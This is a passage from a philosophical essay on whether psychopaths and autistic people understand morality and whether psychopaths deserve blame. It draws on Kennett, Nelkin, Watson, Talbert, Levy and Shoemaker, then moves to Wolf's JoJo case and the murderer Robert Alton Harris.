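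More recent research supports this view of autism. *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* reports that autistic people on average have low cognitive empathy but normal or higher affective empathy. Some autistic people also have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying emotions, which may limit which of other people's feelings they can recognise. Even so, the old description of autism as a general lack of empathy seems wrong. Most autistic people appear to have affective empathy, so they do not show that a person can understand morality without it.

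The other half of Bollard's contrast, the claim that psychopaths have intact cognitive empathy, is less secure. Wonderly quotes a rapist with a high psychopathy score who knew that his victims were frightened but said he didn't really understand it. He explained that he had been scared himself and "it wasn't unpleasant". He could name the feeling and predict what a frightened woman would do, but he seems to have missed what made it bad for her. Whether his cognitive empathy is intact depends on whether cognitive empathy includes knowing what makes a feeling bad for the person who has it.

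The laboratory evidence about caring is also indirect. A common measure is skin conductance, which rises when a person is stressed or afraid. A low reading while someone watches another person suffer therefore shows that the suffering does not alarm the observer, who may still care about it.

### Following rules and caring about what they protect

Bollard also questions whether Sinclair's story is evidence of reverence for reason. Sinclair may have wanted to do the right thing, whatever it was, but may instead have wanted to fit in by doing what people normally do, or simply to comfort the person. The story is compatible with all three motives, and only the first is Kantian. Bollard suggests that affective empathy helps people act from duty by alerting them to distress that calls for a response. This is a plausible reason to think empathy is useful, though Grandin's tapes suggest that a person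 can sometimes get the same information in other ways.

*Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality in People Who Are Diagnosed With Mild Forms of Autism* (Coelho, Bonatti and colleagues, 2022) summarises Victoria McGeer's alternative to both views. McGeer agrees with Kennett that autistic people often live by rules and that empathy does not explain their moral behaviour, but she denies that reverence for reason explains it. In her view, autistic people learn many rules as they grow up, and their feelings make some of these matter more to them than others. The feeling need not be sympathy, since a strong wish for order could also make someone care about a rule against lying. On this view, moral agency depends on emotion but not on any particular emotion.

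A person who cares about order might, however, care about rules without caring about what they protect. A talk at Autscape, a conference organised by and for autistic people, quotes David Shoemaker's suggestion that autistic people's ends "may be less about doing the right thing" than about keeping to the rules they have learned. This would make them like Anna with her memorised list. The speaker objects that this seems wrong, and Sinclair's story supports the objection. Anna's list did not cover a sobbing stranger, so she would have had no idea what to do and no reason to keep looking for an answer. Sinclair had no rule either, but kept trying to find out what would help. This makes Sinclair more like David, who gives weight to the patient's interests, but with difficulty reading those interests from a face.

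To get beyond single anecdotes, Coelho and colleagues analysed ten autobiographies by autistic people. They found that the writers empathise with others, though in different ways from non-autistic people, and concluded that this supports sentimentalism. The books are good evidence against the claim that autistic people lack empathy, but weaker evidence that empathy is what makes the writers moral, because they also reason about what to do. Most of the writers had also grown up without a correct diagnosis and had worked out their own strategies for fitting in, which may partly explain their reliance on rules.

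### Views that require more than one ability

Several philosophers reject the choice between feeling and reason. John Deigh starts from Kant's idea of consistency but thinks it requires a kind of empathy. Mere consistency is too weak, because somebody who takes milk in his tea on Monday and not on Tuesday is inconsistent without being irrational. Sharing other people's feelings is not enough either, since a sadist arguably has to do that to enjoy their pain. Deigh thinks moral understanding requires "mature empathy", which means seeing that other people's interests give one reasons, and being able to settle conflicts between those interests and one's own. A psychopath might be unable to see other people's interests as reasons, or might see them as reasons but fall back on his own point of view when they conflict with his own interests.

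Walter Glannon argued in 1997 that deep knowledge of right and wrong has cognitive, emotional and volitional parts, and that psychopaths are at least partly responsible for their actions. He drew on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to the frontal lobes. Damasio thinks that people learn to associate possible outcomes with good or bad feelings, which he calls somatic markers, and that these feelings narrow the options they consider. One patient, Elliot, lost his job, his marriage and his income after a tumour damaged his frontal lobes. If Damasio is right, a lack of emotion can itself damage practical reason, which makes it harder to tell whether a psychopath lacks emotion or practical reason. However, Malatesti, in *Moral Understanding in the Psychopath*, doubts that this explanation extends from brain-damaged patients to psychopaths.

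In 2008 Maibom argued that psychopaths' empathy and practical reason are impaired but not absent, and that they have enough of each for deep moral understanding. Later brain scans support part of this. In one experiment, regions linked with empathy responded normally when experimenters told psychopathic offenders to empathize with a person whose hand was being slapped. In another, offenders' brain responses to pictures of painful situations were close to normal when they imagined the pain happening to themselves, but weak when they imagined it happening to someone else.

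Maibom also questions whether understanding why harm is wrong has to involve the victim's suffering. Most cultures permit harm to criminals and enemy soldiers, with whom people rarely empathise, so the thought of hurting a human being does not automatically produce empathy. In Maibom's view, a believer who thinks harm is wrong because God forbids it understands the prohibition deeply enough to be responsible for breaking it. If so, it would be unfair to demand a deeper understanding from psychopaths.

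This is a good argument against making empathy a universal requirement, but it does not show that psychopaths meet some other requirement. The believer takes God's command seriously and organises part of his life around it. A psychopath may be able to repeat that God forbids murder but attach no more importance to the command than to the victim's pain. Having some empathy also does not guarantee having enough, just as someone with very poor eyesight can see but may be unable to read a warning sign in time.

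### Whether the evidence can decide

Malatesti surveyed the dispute between sentimentalists and rationalists in 2009 and concluded that the data on psychopaths do not settle it. Sentimentalists can point to psychopaths' weak responses to fear and sadness in others, and rationalists to their problems with attention and with changing their behaviour. Since psychopaths have both sets of problems, each side can explain the same moral failings. Malatesti adds that both theories, if there are independent grounds for accepting them, imply that psychopaths have deficits that may affect their moral understanding.

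The case for a stalemate has become stronger since then. Much of the argument on both sides was meant to explain why psychopaths fail to tell moral rules from conventions, but later studies did not replicate that failure, as Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan point out in *Psychopathy*. Psychopaths also differ among themselves. Those with low anxiety do worse on tasks related to empathy, while those with high anxiety do worse on some tests of practical reason, so a theory that fits one group well may fit the other badly. Better experiments could show which impairments go with which moral mistakes. But whether a person who reasons well and feels nothing understands that cruelty is wrong depends on what understanding is, which experiments could not settle.

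Psychopaths get angry, enjoy themselves and can be afraid, so they are not an example of an agent with no emotions at all. The accounts differ on whether such an agent could understand morality. Prinz would say that it could not make moral judgements. McGeer's view implies the same, since nothing would make one rule matter to it more than another. Nichols would allow that it could learn rules against harm, but not that it could judge harm to be wrong in the way most people do. On Glannon's view, it could have at most part of the deep knowledge of right and wrong. On Maibom's argument, it would not have to be moved by suffering, but it would need some other basis for norms against harm, and enough practical reason to act on them.

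Kennett's account looks the easiest for an emotionless agent to satisfy, because it requires only a concern to act as reason demands. But she accepts that this concern may involve feeling, such as displeasure at finding one's thoughts in conflict, and notes that Kant himself treated "moral feeling" as a precondition for responding to reason. An emotionless agent would need something else that served the same function. *Legal Responsibility* imagines a person who has always been indifferent to other people's distress, or amused by it, and who never harms anyone because "It's the inconsistency that bothers me". A sentimentalist would doubt that this person understands what is wrong with hurting people. A strict rationalist could reply that he understands it perfectly well, but he is still not an example of an emotionless agent, because inconsistency bothers him.

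## The psychopath who knows his act is forbidden: three views of blame

Philosophers who argue about blaming psychopaths usually set aside the mixed evidence from prisons and imagine someone who completely lacks the disputed capacity. Suppose Erik wants money for beer, so he twists a shop assistant's arm until she opens the till. He knows that he is hurting her and that the law forbids it, and he would let go at once if he saw a police officer. But he cannot see her pain as a reason to stop, except when it might get him into trouble.

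Like Clara, the nurse who could explain why reading a patient's diary is wrong but did not care, Erik can say which considerations other people treat as moral reasons. But he is unable to give those considerations any weight, whereas Clara might be able to but doesn't.

There are three main views about someone like Erik. Dana Nelkin (2015) denies that he is cruel or open to blame. Gary Watson (2011) argues that he is cruel but that nobody can properly hold him accountable. T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert think his victim may resent him much as she would any other robber. Talbert's *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (2021) compares all three views and defends the third. Their supporters can agree about what Erik did and thought, so they disagree mainly about what blame requires.

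### Lack of respect and disrespect

Nelkin distinguishes between lacking respect for someone and showing her disrespect. A branch that falls on the assistant's arm shows her neither respect nor contempt. On Nelkin's view, an ordinary robber does show contempt, because he can understand that her pain counts against hurting her. Talbert quotes Nelkin describing this fault as a kind of indifference, possible only when someone "is aware of something and still does not care". Erik is merely insensitive, because he cannot grasp the moral importance of the pain. Nelkin adds that a psychopath who liked making people happy would not be kind, and she infers that Erik is not cruel. Talbert replies that her reasoning would also excuse many ordinary people who fail to notice that they are doing wrong.

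Lacking respect is clearly different from showing disrespect, but it is less clear that Erik only lacks respect. Unlike the branch, he has noticed the assistant's pain and concluded that it makes no difference to what he should do.

Levy argued in 2007 that psychopaths are not to blame, starting from Blair's finding about moral and conventional rules. If Erik sees hurting someone as merely against the rules, he does not understand what is distinctive about the moral demand he violates, so his act cannot express the ill will that moral blame responds to.

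On this argument, Erik deserves less blame than it first seems. Someone who jumps a queue breaks a convention, but he also upsets people who had good reason to expect others to follow it. Many conventions have this kind of moral support. If Erik cannot appreciate that support, he deserves only the sort of blame people deserve for breaking the most trivial conventions, such as the rules of fashion.

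The failure to replicate Blair's finding weakened the argument. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols also objected that people without empathy may still be able to learn what morality forbids, and that knowing an act is against the rules may be enough for responsibility. Levy therefore offered two further arguments, meant to work even if psychopaths have moral knowledge.

### The argument from content

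Both arguments concern what Levy calls the content of an action, which depends on what the agent intends and on which facts he is aware of and treats as possibly relevant. Levy borrows a ranking from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. An action has the most moral content when the agent is responding to moral reasons, less when he disregards moral reasons he is aware of, and least when he does not register those reasons even as something to ignore.

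The first argument runs as follows:

1. How much blame an action deserves depends partly on its moral content.
2. A harmful action has little moral content if the agent does not register the moral reasons against it, even as reasons to set aside.
3. A psychopath may know the rules, and know that he is causing distress, but he does not register the distress as a moral reason.
4. His harmful actions therefore have little moral content and deserve correspondingly little blame.

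Levy returns here to his anthropologist, who cares about her hosts' moral rules only because her hosts care about them. He thinks a psychopath is even more detached from the rules of his own society. A psychopath in a slave-owning society might break its rules by failing to help hunt down an escaped slave. On Levy's view, this would have no significant moral content, because the psychopath would be neither responding to a genuine moral reason nor ignoring one. Levy argues that, from the psychopath's point of view, breaking a rule against assault is no different.

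The two cases are alike as far as the rules are concerned, but Erik is aware of more than rules. He need not be thinking about anyone's suffering when he stays at home instead of joining the hunt, but he knows he is hurting the assistant when he twists her arm. Levy accepts that a psychopath can know he is hurting someone and deliberately ignore it, but says that he does not ignore it as a moral reason. Nelkin and Talbert's disagreement is about whether that matters, so the argument gives little independent support to Nelkin's side.

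Levy's second argument concerns mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future from the inside:

1. Persons, unlike most animals, see themselves as continuing through time and have long-term plans and projects.
2. Harming a person is usually worse than harming an animal because it interferes with those plans, and killing a person ends them.
3. Nobody can intend this kind of harm, or defy the special reasons against it, without understanding what it is to be a person.
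4. Someone with a serious impairment in mental time travel probably does not understand this.
5. Some psychopaths have such an impairment.
6. They therefore intend, at most, the kind of harm that other people intend when they hurt an animal, and they deserve much less blame.

Some of the evidence comes from Robert Hare's interviews. One prisoner said that he was going to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of them. Another said that the man he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life", as if the victim were still alive to apply it. Experiments have also found that psychopaths remember emotional material poorly, but Levy notes that weak emotions might explain this without any fault in memory.

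The fourth premise seems doubtful. A man can be hopeless at planning his own future and still know that other people have plans. A swindler who sells a fake pension, for example, relies on the buyer's wish to retire. A psychopath might also be furious when someone ruins his own plans, which would suggest that he knows what this sort of harm is. Philosophers disagree about whether such anger would be resentment. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Being Amoral* describes an argument that it would not, because resenting somebody for treading on your foot involves seeing yourself as bound by the same demand, and psychopaths do not see themselves that way. John Deigh disagrees. If he is right, psychopaths understand more about wronging a person than Levy's argument allows.

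Levy thinks the argument mainly excuses lower-functioning psychopaths, who are more likely to commit violent crimes. Some other psychopaths pursue careers successfully for years, so their mental time travel cannot be very poor. Even for the lower-functioning group, the argument supports reducing blame more clearly than removing it, because people also blame someone who tortures a dog.

### A predator called Psychlops

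Watson, whom Talbert quotes, thinks that psychopaths are "not just dangerous but cruel". They can reflect on the pain they cause and endorse causing it, and they can oppose another person's aims simply because those aims are hers, so the cruelty is attributable to them. But Watson thinks that holding someone accountable means addressing moral demands to him, which makes sense only if he is capable of mutual recognition. On this view, the assistant can correctly call Erik cruel, but it makes no sense for her to demand that he respect her.

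Sinnott-Armstrong reaches much the same verdict. He thinks psychopaths' acts are attributable to them because those acts express stable vices, but that psychopaths are not accountable for them because they are not receptive to moral reasons.

Watson also asked how sophisticated an agent's thinking must be before the agent can be malicious. He imagined a creature called Psychlops. The only practical judgements it can make are that a thing's flavour counts in favour of eating it, and that whatever leads to a tasty meal is therefore worth doing. If Psychlops kills you, its behaviour implies that the lethal effects of eating you do not matter. Yet Watson thinks Psychlops is too simple to be malicious and is merely ferocious.

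This is a problem for Talbert, who argued in 2008 that a psychopath shows contempt by judging that your pain is no reason for him not to act. Psychlops implicitly makes such a judgement without showing contempt. Nelkin suspects that Erik can show no more ill will than Psychlops, because both are unable to see other people's interests as reasons. Watson allows that human psychopaths can show ill will because they are far more sophisticated than Psychlops. They live among other people as colleagues, competitors and relatives, and their attitudes affect those relationships. Talbert adds that a psychopath, like most people and unlike Psychlops, weighs many kinds of reasons.

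Sophistication is not enough, since a predator could be much cleverer than Psychlops at catching its prey and still be merely ferocious. But it does enable Erik to know, as Psychlops could not, that the assistant regards her pain as a reason for him to stop. He is aware of her point of view and dismisses it. A psychopath who hurts her because she hates it goes further, since her objection is part of what attracts him. It would be strange to deny that such a psychopath is cruel just because he cannot see that the objection has moral force. Erik is a less obvious case, because he only wants beer money.

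Watson also faces the objection that he blames too little. Some critics point to an "incorrigible" slave owner who cannot appreciate the moral demands that his slaves make. According to Kimberly Ferzan's 2015 review of Nelkin's paper in Jotwell, an online law journal, these critics think the slaves will surely hold him accountable, not just judge his character to be bad. Nelkin disagrees. She holds that the slave owner is not accountable if he truly cannot grasp the demand, but that his wrongs still reflect on his character because, unlike the psychopath, he has a capacity to appreciate moral demands. She therefore keeps Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability, but thinks the psychopath is the wrong example of it.

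### The judgement that her pain is no reason to stop

Talbert's own case for blame starts from what psychopaths have in common with other wrongdoers. An imagined second robber, Frida, twists another shop assistant's arm. She can recognise moral reasons, but they do not cross her mind. She sees that hurting the man will get her the money, and she hurts him. Erik's thoughts are the same, and the only difference is that he lacks the capacity Frida fails to use. Talbert does not think this difference can justify resenting Frida but not Erik.

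This is persuasive as a claim about what the two robberies express, because neither robber is thinking about the victim's moral standing, but it is less persuasive as a claim about fairness. Frida could have seen what was wrong with hurting the man and stopped for that reason, whereas Erik could not. Unused capacities sometimes matter to blame. A lifeguard who fails to see a drowning swimmer because he is reading is at fault, but a blind man on the same beach who also fails to notice the swimmer is not. Talbert could reply that the blind man does not know that anyone is drowning, while Erik knows that he is causing pain.

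Talbert then considers what resentment represents. Fear represents something as dangerous, so it fits only what is dangerous. If resentment represents the wrongdoer as someone who could have recognised the moral reasons against his act, as Strabbing's account implies, it does not fit Erik. But resentment may contain only the thought that someone intentionally and unjustifiably treated me in a way I did not deserve, in which case it fits Erik as well as it fits Frida.

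Talbert finds the simpler account plausible, but his view does not depend on it. Even if "resentment" properly applies only to the more complex emotion, he thinks we can feel a closely related one when a rational agent deliberately sets himself against our interests. Feeling and expressing this emotion would be very much like blaming. This makes his view easier to accept, but it also brings it closer to its rivals. Nelkin could agree that the assistant has good reason to be angry with Erik, and deny only that she may demand an apology or think that he deserves to suffer.

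Ramirez, in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, also divides blame into different emotions. He thinks hatred, contempt and disgust can fit a psychopath, because the psychopath's judgement that other people do not matter is an evaluation, even if not a moral one. Resentment and indignation would be unfair, because the psychopath cannot understand moral reasons. Ramirez compares him to an atheist who works on a holy day in a religious community. Her neighbours would be unfair to condemn her in religious terms, but they may show contempt for the values her choice expresses.

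The comparison does little to help Ramirez, because anyone who thinks the atheist is right about religion will find the neighbours' contempt unjustified too. If contempt fits Erik, it is presumably because the assistant's pain is a reason to stop, whether or not Erik can see it. When a reader suggested that other people's pain might be irrelevant to a psychopath's decisions, Sinnott-Armstrong replied that a psychopath has some reason not to cause intense pain even if he denies it.

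### Making a demand and making a protest

Watson describes resentment as "incipiently communicative". According to Talbert, he means that resenting someone commits you to thinking it would be appropriate to address them about what they did, even if you never do. If blame is a form of address, it needs someone who can understand it. Ramirez says that, on theories like this, holding a psychopath accountable would be like resenting a foul-mouthed parrot.

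One can also think of blame as protest, which does not need a receptive audience. People protest against governments they know will not listen. When the assistant says Erik had no right to hurt her, she may be speaking to her colleagues or to a court, or just refusing to accept that her pain does not matter. This account of blame fits Talbert's position, because Erik did judge that her pain was no reason to stop.

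It does not avoid Nelkin's objection completely. It makes no sense to protest against an avalanche, so Erik's act must contain something that the assistant can reject. On Nelkin's view, that cannot be a judgement about her moral standing, because Erik cannot form one. But he can judge that her pain gives him no reason to stop. That judgement seems enough to protest against, because it is false and she suffers because of it.

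Blaming Erik might also be useful. It could remind bystanders that people will not tolerate assault, and it could give Erik a selfish reason to behave better next time. But these reasons for expressing blame do not show that Erik deserves it, since they would be equally good reasons for scolding a two-year-old.

### Unaware of the reasons or unmoved by them

David Shoemaker argues that because psychopaths do not share other people's feelings, they are insensitive to the moral reasons those feelings provide, and so are not morally responsible when they ignore those reasons. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, objects that "insensitive" could mean either unaware of the reasons or aware of them but unmoved.

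Suppose first that he is unaware of these reasons. His unawareness might well excuse him, but it does not follow from the emotional deficit Shoemaker describes. Shoemaker thinks psychopaths understand other people's feelings but do not share them. Someone who understands that the assistant is terrified could surely know that her terror is a reason to stop, even if he feels nothing himself.

Now suppose that he is aware of the reasons but unmoved by them. A lack of shared feeling could easily explain this, but it is hard to see why being unmoved should excuse him. Finlay says that escaping blame would be too easy if one only had to be unmoved by one's moral reasons. He adds that someone who was merely unmoved would not make the mistakes that psychopaths apparently made in Blair's experiment, such as citing the rules when asked why harming somebody is wrong.

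Finlay considers a possible defence of Shoemaker's view, that recognising a reason consists partly in giving it weight. A man unmoved by the assistant's pain would then not recognise it as a reason, just as Clara would have missed something about the diary. Finlay thinks this defence fails for psychopaths. They obviously give other people's welfare no weight in their own decisions, so their moral verdicts must be attempts to match what others would say. If they understood other people's feelings, he argues, they would make fewer mistakes in predicting what others would say.

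This reply is weaker now than it was in 2011, because psychopaths' answers in the later tests were mostly close to normal. But if failing to give a reason weight is enough to excuse someone, Clara and every other callous person are excused too. Shoemaker could reply that Erik is unable to give the assistant's pain any weight, whereas a merely callous person could do so. The emotional deficit would then matter because it makes Erik unable to respond, and Talbert would again deny that this inability makes a difference.

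Shoemaker gave a different reply in correspondence with Finlay. He accepted that psychopaths may know about other people's feelings only in the way that a person blind from birth knows about colours. She can learn that the sky is blue, but not what blue looks like. Finlay answers that this would be a failure to understand feelings, and that calling it a failure to share them is misleading. This description would fit the rapist who knew that his victims were frightened but said that his own fear had not been unpleasant. If he did not know what was bad about their fear, he was ignorant of part of what he was doing to them, and ignorance is a more familiar excuse than being unmoved. Still, a victim who begs him to stop gives him strong evidence that her fear is bad for her, whatever his own fear is like.

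Finlay tentatively suggests that psychopaths may be morally but not criminally responsible. When a psychopath knows the facts that make his act wrong, and does it because he is indifferent to such reasons, it is not unjust to think badly of his character, but it may be unjust to punish him for what he never had the power to avoid. This is close to Watson's position, because it permits an unfavourable judgement of Erik but not the harsher treatment that often goes with it.

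### Colour blindness

The comparison with colour vision is much older than Shoemaker's argument. Ramirez quotes the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern idea of psychopathy. Cleckley wrote that one of his patients seemed colour-blind to a whole side of human life, including goodness, evil, love and horror. The patient could repeat the words and say he understood, but he had no way of discovering that he did not.

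A driver who cannot tell red from green can learn that the top light means stop. Nobody blames him for failing to see red, but if he sees that the top light is on and drives through anyway, his colour blindness is no excuse. Erik likewise knows that the law forbids twisting people's arms, so the comparison with colour blindness supports excusing psychopaths less clearly than it seems to. But the driver also understands what traffic lights are for. He does not want to kill anyone, and he needs the position of the light only to find out when to stop. Erik has no comparable grasp of what the rule against assault protects, so the rule gives him a reason to stop only when breaking it might have bad consequences for him.

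The comparison also assumes that psychopaths fail to see moral reasons. Someone who thinks that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care will compare them to a driver who sees the red light but does not care, rather than to a colour-blind driver.

Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, a book published in 2021, tries to show that psychopaths are unable to see the reasons. He too compares talking to a psychopath about other people's needs with describing colours to someone who sees only in black and white. His main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

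1. Nobody is responsible for failing to act on reasons that he cannot recognise as reasons.
2. Psychopaths cannot recognise the reasons that other people's interests, needs and concerns give them.
3. Psychopaths are therefore not responsible for failing to act on those reasons.

Baxter contrasts the psychopath with a man who attacks a stranger because he deludedly believes the stranger is an alien bent on destroying humanity. This man cannot respond properly to his reasons because he is wrong about the facts. The psychopath has no such delusion, and Baxter accepts that a lack of concern is not an excuse in itself. But he thinks the psychopath is excused because he lacks the capacity to see other people as valuable. Baxter thinks that people need emotions to engage with what is valuable, and that empathy helps them develop the ability to see value in others. He does not rely on Blair's experiments,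 so the failure to replicate them does not damage his argument.

Talbert would reject the first premise, and the second is difficult to establish, because someone who gives little weight to other people's pain may still be able to give it more. Baxter's conclusion is also narrower than a general exemption. Erik can recognise the risk of prison as a reason to leave the till alone, so the argument does not excuse him for ignoring that risk. But ignoring it is only imprudent, and his imprudence gives the assistant no grounds for complaint.

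Baxter also warns against treating the answer as obvious. R. Jay Wallace lists psychopaths among the accepted exemptions from responsibility, but Baxter has trouble working out his own intuitions, and says that many people he has talked to do too. If so, neither side can rely on a shared intuition about Erik.

### What the evidence could change

Some of these disagreements depend on what psychopaths are like. Nobody knows how many prisoners resemble Erik, who reasons well about everything except other people's interests. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* explains why such a case interests philosophers. Some think a general capacity for practical reasoning is enough for responsibility, and others think a person must also be able to grasp moral reasons, so they disagree about someone with only the general capacity. They might agree about a man whose planning and self-control were also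 severely impaired, because he would lack both capacities.

It also matters whether psychopaths are unable to respond to moral reasons or merely fail to. If Newman's attention-based explanation is right, some of them may have the capacity that Erik lacks, and Nelkin, Watson and Baxter would then have much less reason to excuse them. Levy predicts that psychopaths with no incentive to make a good impression would, if asked the right questions, deny that some moral rules bind them. Consistent denials would be evidence that their correct verdicts are not beliefs of their own, but would not show that they could never come to hold such beliefs.

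None of this would change Talbert's verdict, because he would blame a prisoner with or without the capacity. His verdict could change if a man did not realise that he was causing pain, or did not act on a judgement about reasons at all, because the man would then not have judged that his victim's pain was no reason to stop.

An experiment could not settle whether blame requires the capacity for moral understanding. The answer probably depends on what the person who blames is doing. The assistant can think Erik callous and protest against what he did, given what he knew and how he chose to act. Demanding remorse is harder to defend, because he cannot give it. Thinking that he deserves to suffer is harder still, since it faces Rosen's objection from fairness. This view is close to Watson's, though it allows the assistant to do more than judge Erik's character.

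## The dictator's son who was taught cruelty

If a psychopath has an excuse, it might be that he fails to feel something or that he fails to understand something, and the two failures are hard to separate. Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) describes a man, JoJo, who seems to fail only in understanding. His father, a brutal dictator, raises him to share his values. As an adult, JoJo imprisons and tortures his subjects much as his father did. Nobody forces him to, he acts on desires he is glad to have, and he is happy to be the sort of man he is.

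JoJo could have ordinary feelings. He could adore his father and worry about his friends. But his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does to his subjects is wrong.

### Values he could not correct

Wolf was arguing against a family of theories that she later called the Real Self View. On these theories, a person is responsible for an act if her values govern her desires and her desires govern what she does. This explains why someone under hypnosis is not responsible, since the act does not come from her values. JoJo's cruelty, however, expresses his values perfectly. Wolf thinks he is still not responsible, because he could not help having those values.

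*Deep Responsibility and "Morality"* (Russell, 2024) explains that Wolf rejects as incoherent the requirement that responsible people must have chosen their values. A choice of values has to be based on something, and a person who has no values yet has nothing to base it on. Wolf also doubts that anyone would want the freedom this requirement describes, because it includes the freedom to act against reason. If a swimmer sees that she ought to save a drowning child and saves him, her inability to decide to let him drown does not make her less responsible.

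Wolf puts sanity in the place of self-creation. A sane person, in her sense, can see the world for what it is, including what is good and bad in it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. JoJo's acts come from values that he endorses.
2. He is not responsible for those acts.
3. Acting from values one endorses is therefore not enough for responsibility.
4. What JoJo lacks cannot be the power to create his own values, because nobody has that.
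5. What he lacks is the ability to form his values "on the basis of what is True and Good".

The second step rests on what Wolf takes to be people's intuitions about JoJo. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that experimental data on those intuitions do not seem to support her. The intuitions could be mistaken, but then Wolf needs another reason to excuse JoJo.

She also needs JoJo's inability to be nearly complete, because a partial excuse would still leave him deserving a great deal of blame. In *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy*, Brink (2013) treats the blame a person deserves as proportional to *W* × *R*, where *W* is the seriousness of the wrong and *R* is the person's responsibility for it. Wolf's example of an ordinary wrongdoer is Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be marking papers. Suppose *W* is 1 for Rose and 1,000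 for JoJo, and Rose is fully responsible, so her *R* is 1. JoJo then deserves more blame than Rose unless his *R* is 0.001 or less.

### A murderer and his childhood

Watson (2012) discusses a real murderer, Robert Alton Harris, in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, a French translation of a 1987 essay. In California in July 1978, Harris, then 25, wanted a car for a bank robbery and took one from two 16-year-old boys who were eating lunch in it. He promised not to hurt them, then shot them both. About fifteen minutes later he was eating one of their hamburgers and laughing at his younger brother for feeling sick.

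Watson thinks that Harris understood the demand to show regard for other people and rejected it. If so, Harris does not have JoJo's excuse. His case is also a problem for the view that blaming a person means inviting him into a moral conversation. Harris would have responded with silence or contempt, so this view would exempt him from blame, and extreme evil would be an excuse. Watson concludes that we can blame people who will never take part in such a conversation.

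Harris's childhood complicates this. His mother gave birth to him more than two months early, hours after his father beat her. She came to blame him for her troubles and pushed him away or hit him when he tried to touch her. One of his sisters remembered him crying at the cinema when Bambi's mother died.

Harris's childhood helps to explain why he was cruel, but it does not show that he wasn't. According to Watson, people who learn about it feel sympathy for the boy but still feel antipathy towards the man, and cannot combine the two into one coherent attitude. They may also suspect that they would have turned out just as badly in his place, which makes them less comfortable about judging him. Watson takes them to be thinking that it is no wonder Harris turned out as he did, not that the murders were inevitable, since other people survive similar childhoods without becoming murderers.

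Some reluctance to blame JoJo may have the same sources. To check, we can imagine a man who has JoJo's values and is just as unable to correct them, but who grew up in a loving home with decent teachers. On Wolf's argument he has the same excuse, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, JoJo's upbringing matters only because it left him unable to appreciate that his acts are wrong. Anyone who finds this man easier to blame than JoJo is probably responding to JoJo's misfortune as well as his inability.

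### Whether blaming JoJo is unfair

R. Jay Wallace argues for requiring moral competence without relying on intuitions about JoJo. Like Watson, he thinks adverse treatment must be fair, and that it is fair only if the person could reasonably be expected to meet the demand. He thinks this requires the ability to grasp moral reasons and to act on them. In two comparisons that Russell describes, Wallace says it is unreasonable to expect a new immigrant to speak the language as fluently as a native, but reasonable to expect a professional athlete to make an easy catch, even if he drops the ball this time. JoJo would be like the immigrant, because other people demand conduct he has not had the chance to learn.

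Russell thinks that JoJo is blameworthy, and that it was JoJo's misfortune to become so. Unlike an animal or a small child, JoJo can understand his subjects' values and why they hate him. But even if he knows that his prisoners consider torture wrong, blaming him seems fair only if he can also see that they are right. A more serious limit on Wallace's argument is that it applies best to blame that harms the wrongdoer, and a prisoner's silent resentment does not harm JoJo.

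Attributionists reject the argument. In their view, a bad upbringing does not cancel what an act shows about the agent. When JoJo has a man tortured, he shows that he thinks the man's agony matters less than his own wishes. JoJo holds that opinion however he came by it, and the man has good reason to object to it. Wolf regards this kind of responsibility as superficial, but Watson disagrees because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks such acts often reveal a person's "fundamental evaluative orientation".

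The attributionists' reply is more convincing for JoJo than for Erik, the psychopathic robber who twists a shop assistant's arm. Dana Nelkin argues that Erik is not cruel, because he cannot make judgements about anyone's moral standing. JoJo seems able to make such judgements, but his are false. He might think that a ruler's subjects have no claim to his mercy. Nelkin's reason for excusing Erik therefore does not obviously apply to JoJo, and the case for excusing JoJo depends on fairness.

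### Being able to understand and actually understanding

Wolf and Wallace ask whether a wrongdoer was able to respond to moral reasons, not whether he did. Brink also requires only the ability, since every wrongdoer would be excused if responsibility required actually responding to those reasons.

Talbert argues that Nelkin's account of cruelty does not allow her to stop at ability. She thinks cruelty requires a judgement with moral content, such as "his moral standing is not a good enough reason to refrain". Frida, the second robber, can recognise moral reasons, but they do not cross her mind when she twists a man's arm. Applied to her, Talbert's argument runs as follows:

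1. An act shows the disrespect that warrants resentment only if the agent grasps the victim's moral claim and rejects it.
2. Nobody can do this without actually being aware of the claim. Being able to become aware of it is not enough.
3. Frida was able to become aware of the man's claim, but she was not aware of it.
4. Her act therefore does not show that kind of disrespect, and he should not resent her.

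The conclusion is hard to accept, because a lot of ordinary wrongdoing is thoughtless. Talbert suggests that Nelkin overlooks the problem because she describes two kinds of competent wrongdoer together. One does not make the effort to grasp the moral facts, while the other grasps them and does not care. Only someone who grasps them can knowingly reject them. (Talbert sets aside people who deliberately avoid thinking about what they are doing, since they already half know that it is wrong.)

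Brink's point does not help Nelkin here. Some people know they are doing wrong and do it anyway, so requiring actual understanding would not excuse every wrongdoer, only those who, like Frida, did not know. Gideon Rosen accepts something close to this. In a 2004 paper that Talbert discusses, he argued that a wrongdoer is blameworthy only if she acted against her own better judgement, or if her ignorance resulted from an earlier occasion when she did. Since we can rarely be confident that either happened, he concluded that we can rarely be confident that anyone is blameworthy.

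A defender of the capacity condition might instead say that Frida's ability changes the meaning of her act: because she could have considered the man's moral standing, by hurting him she implicitly judged that it was not a good enough reason to stop. Talbert accepts that this would be a difference between Frida and Erik, but doubts that it is enough to justify blaming only Frida. It is also doubtful that she made any such judgement. People overlook things that matter to them. Randy drove past the shop without remembering the bourbon he had promised to buy, but he need not have judged that his promise was unimportant.

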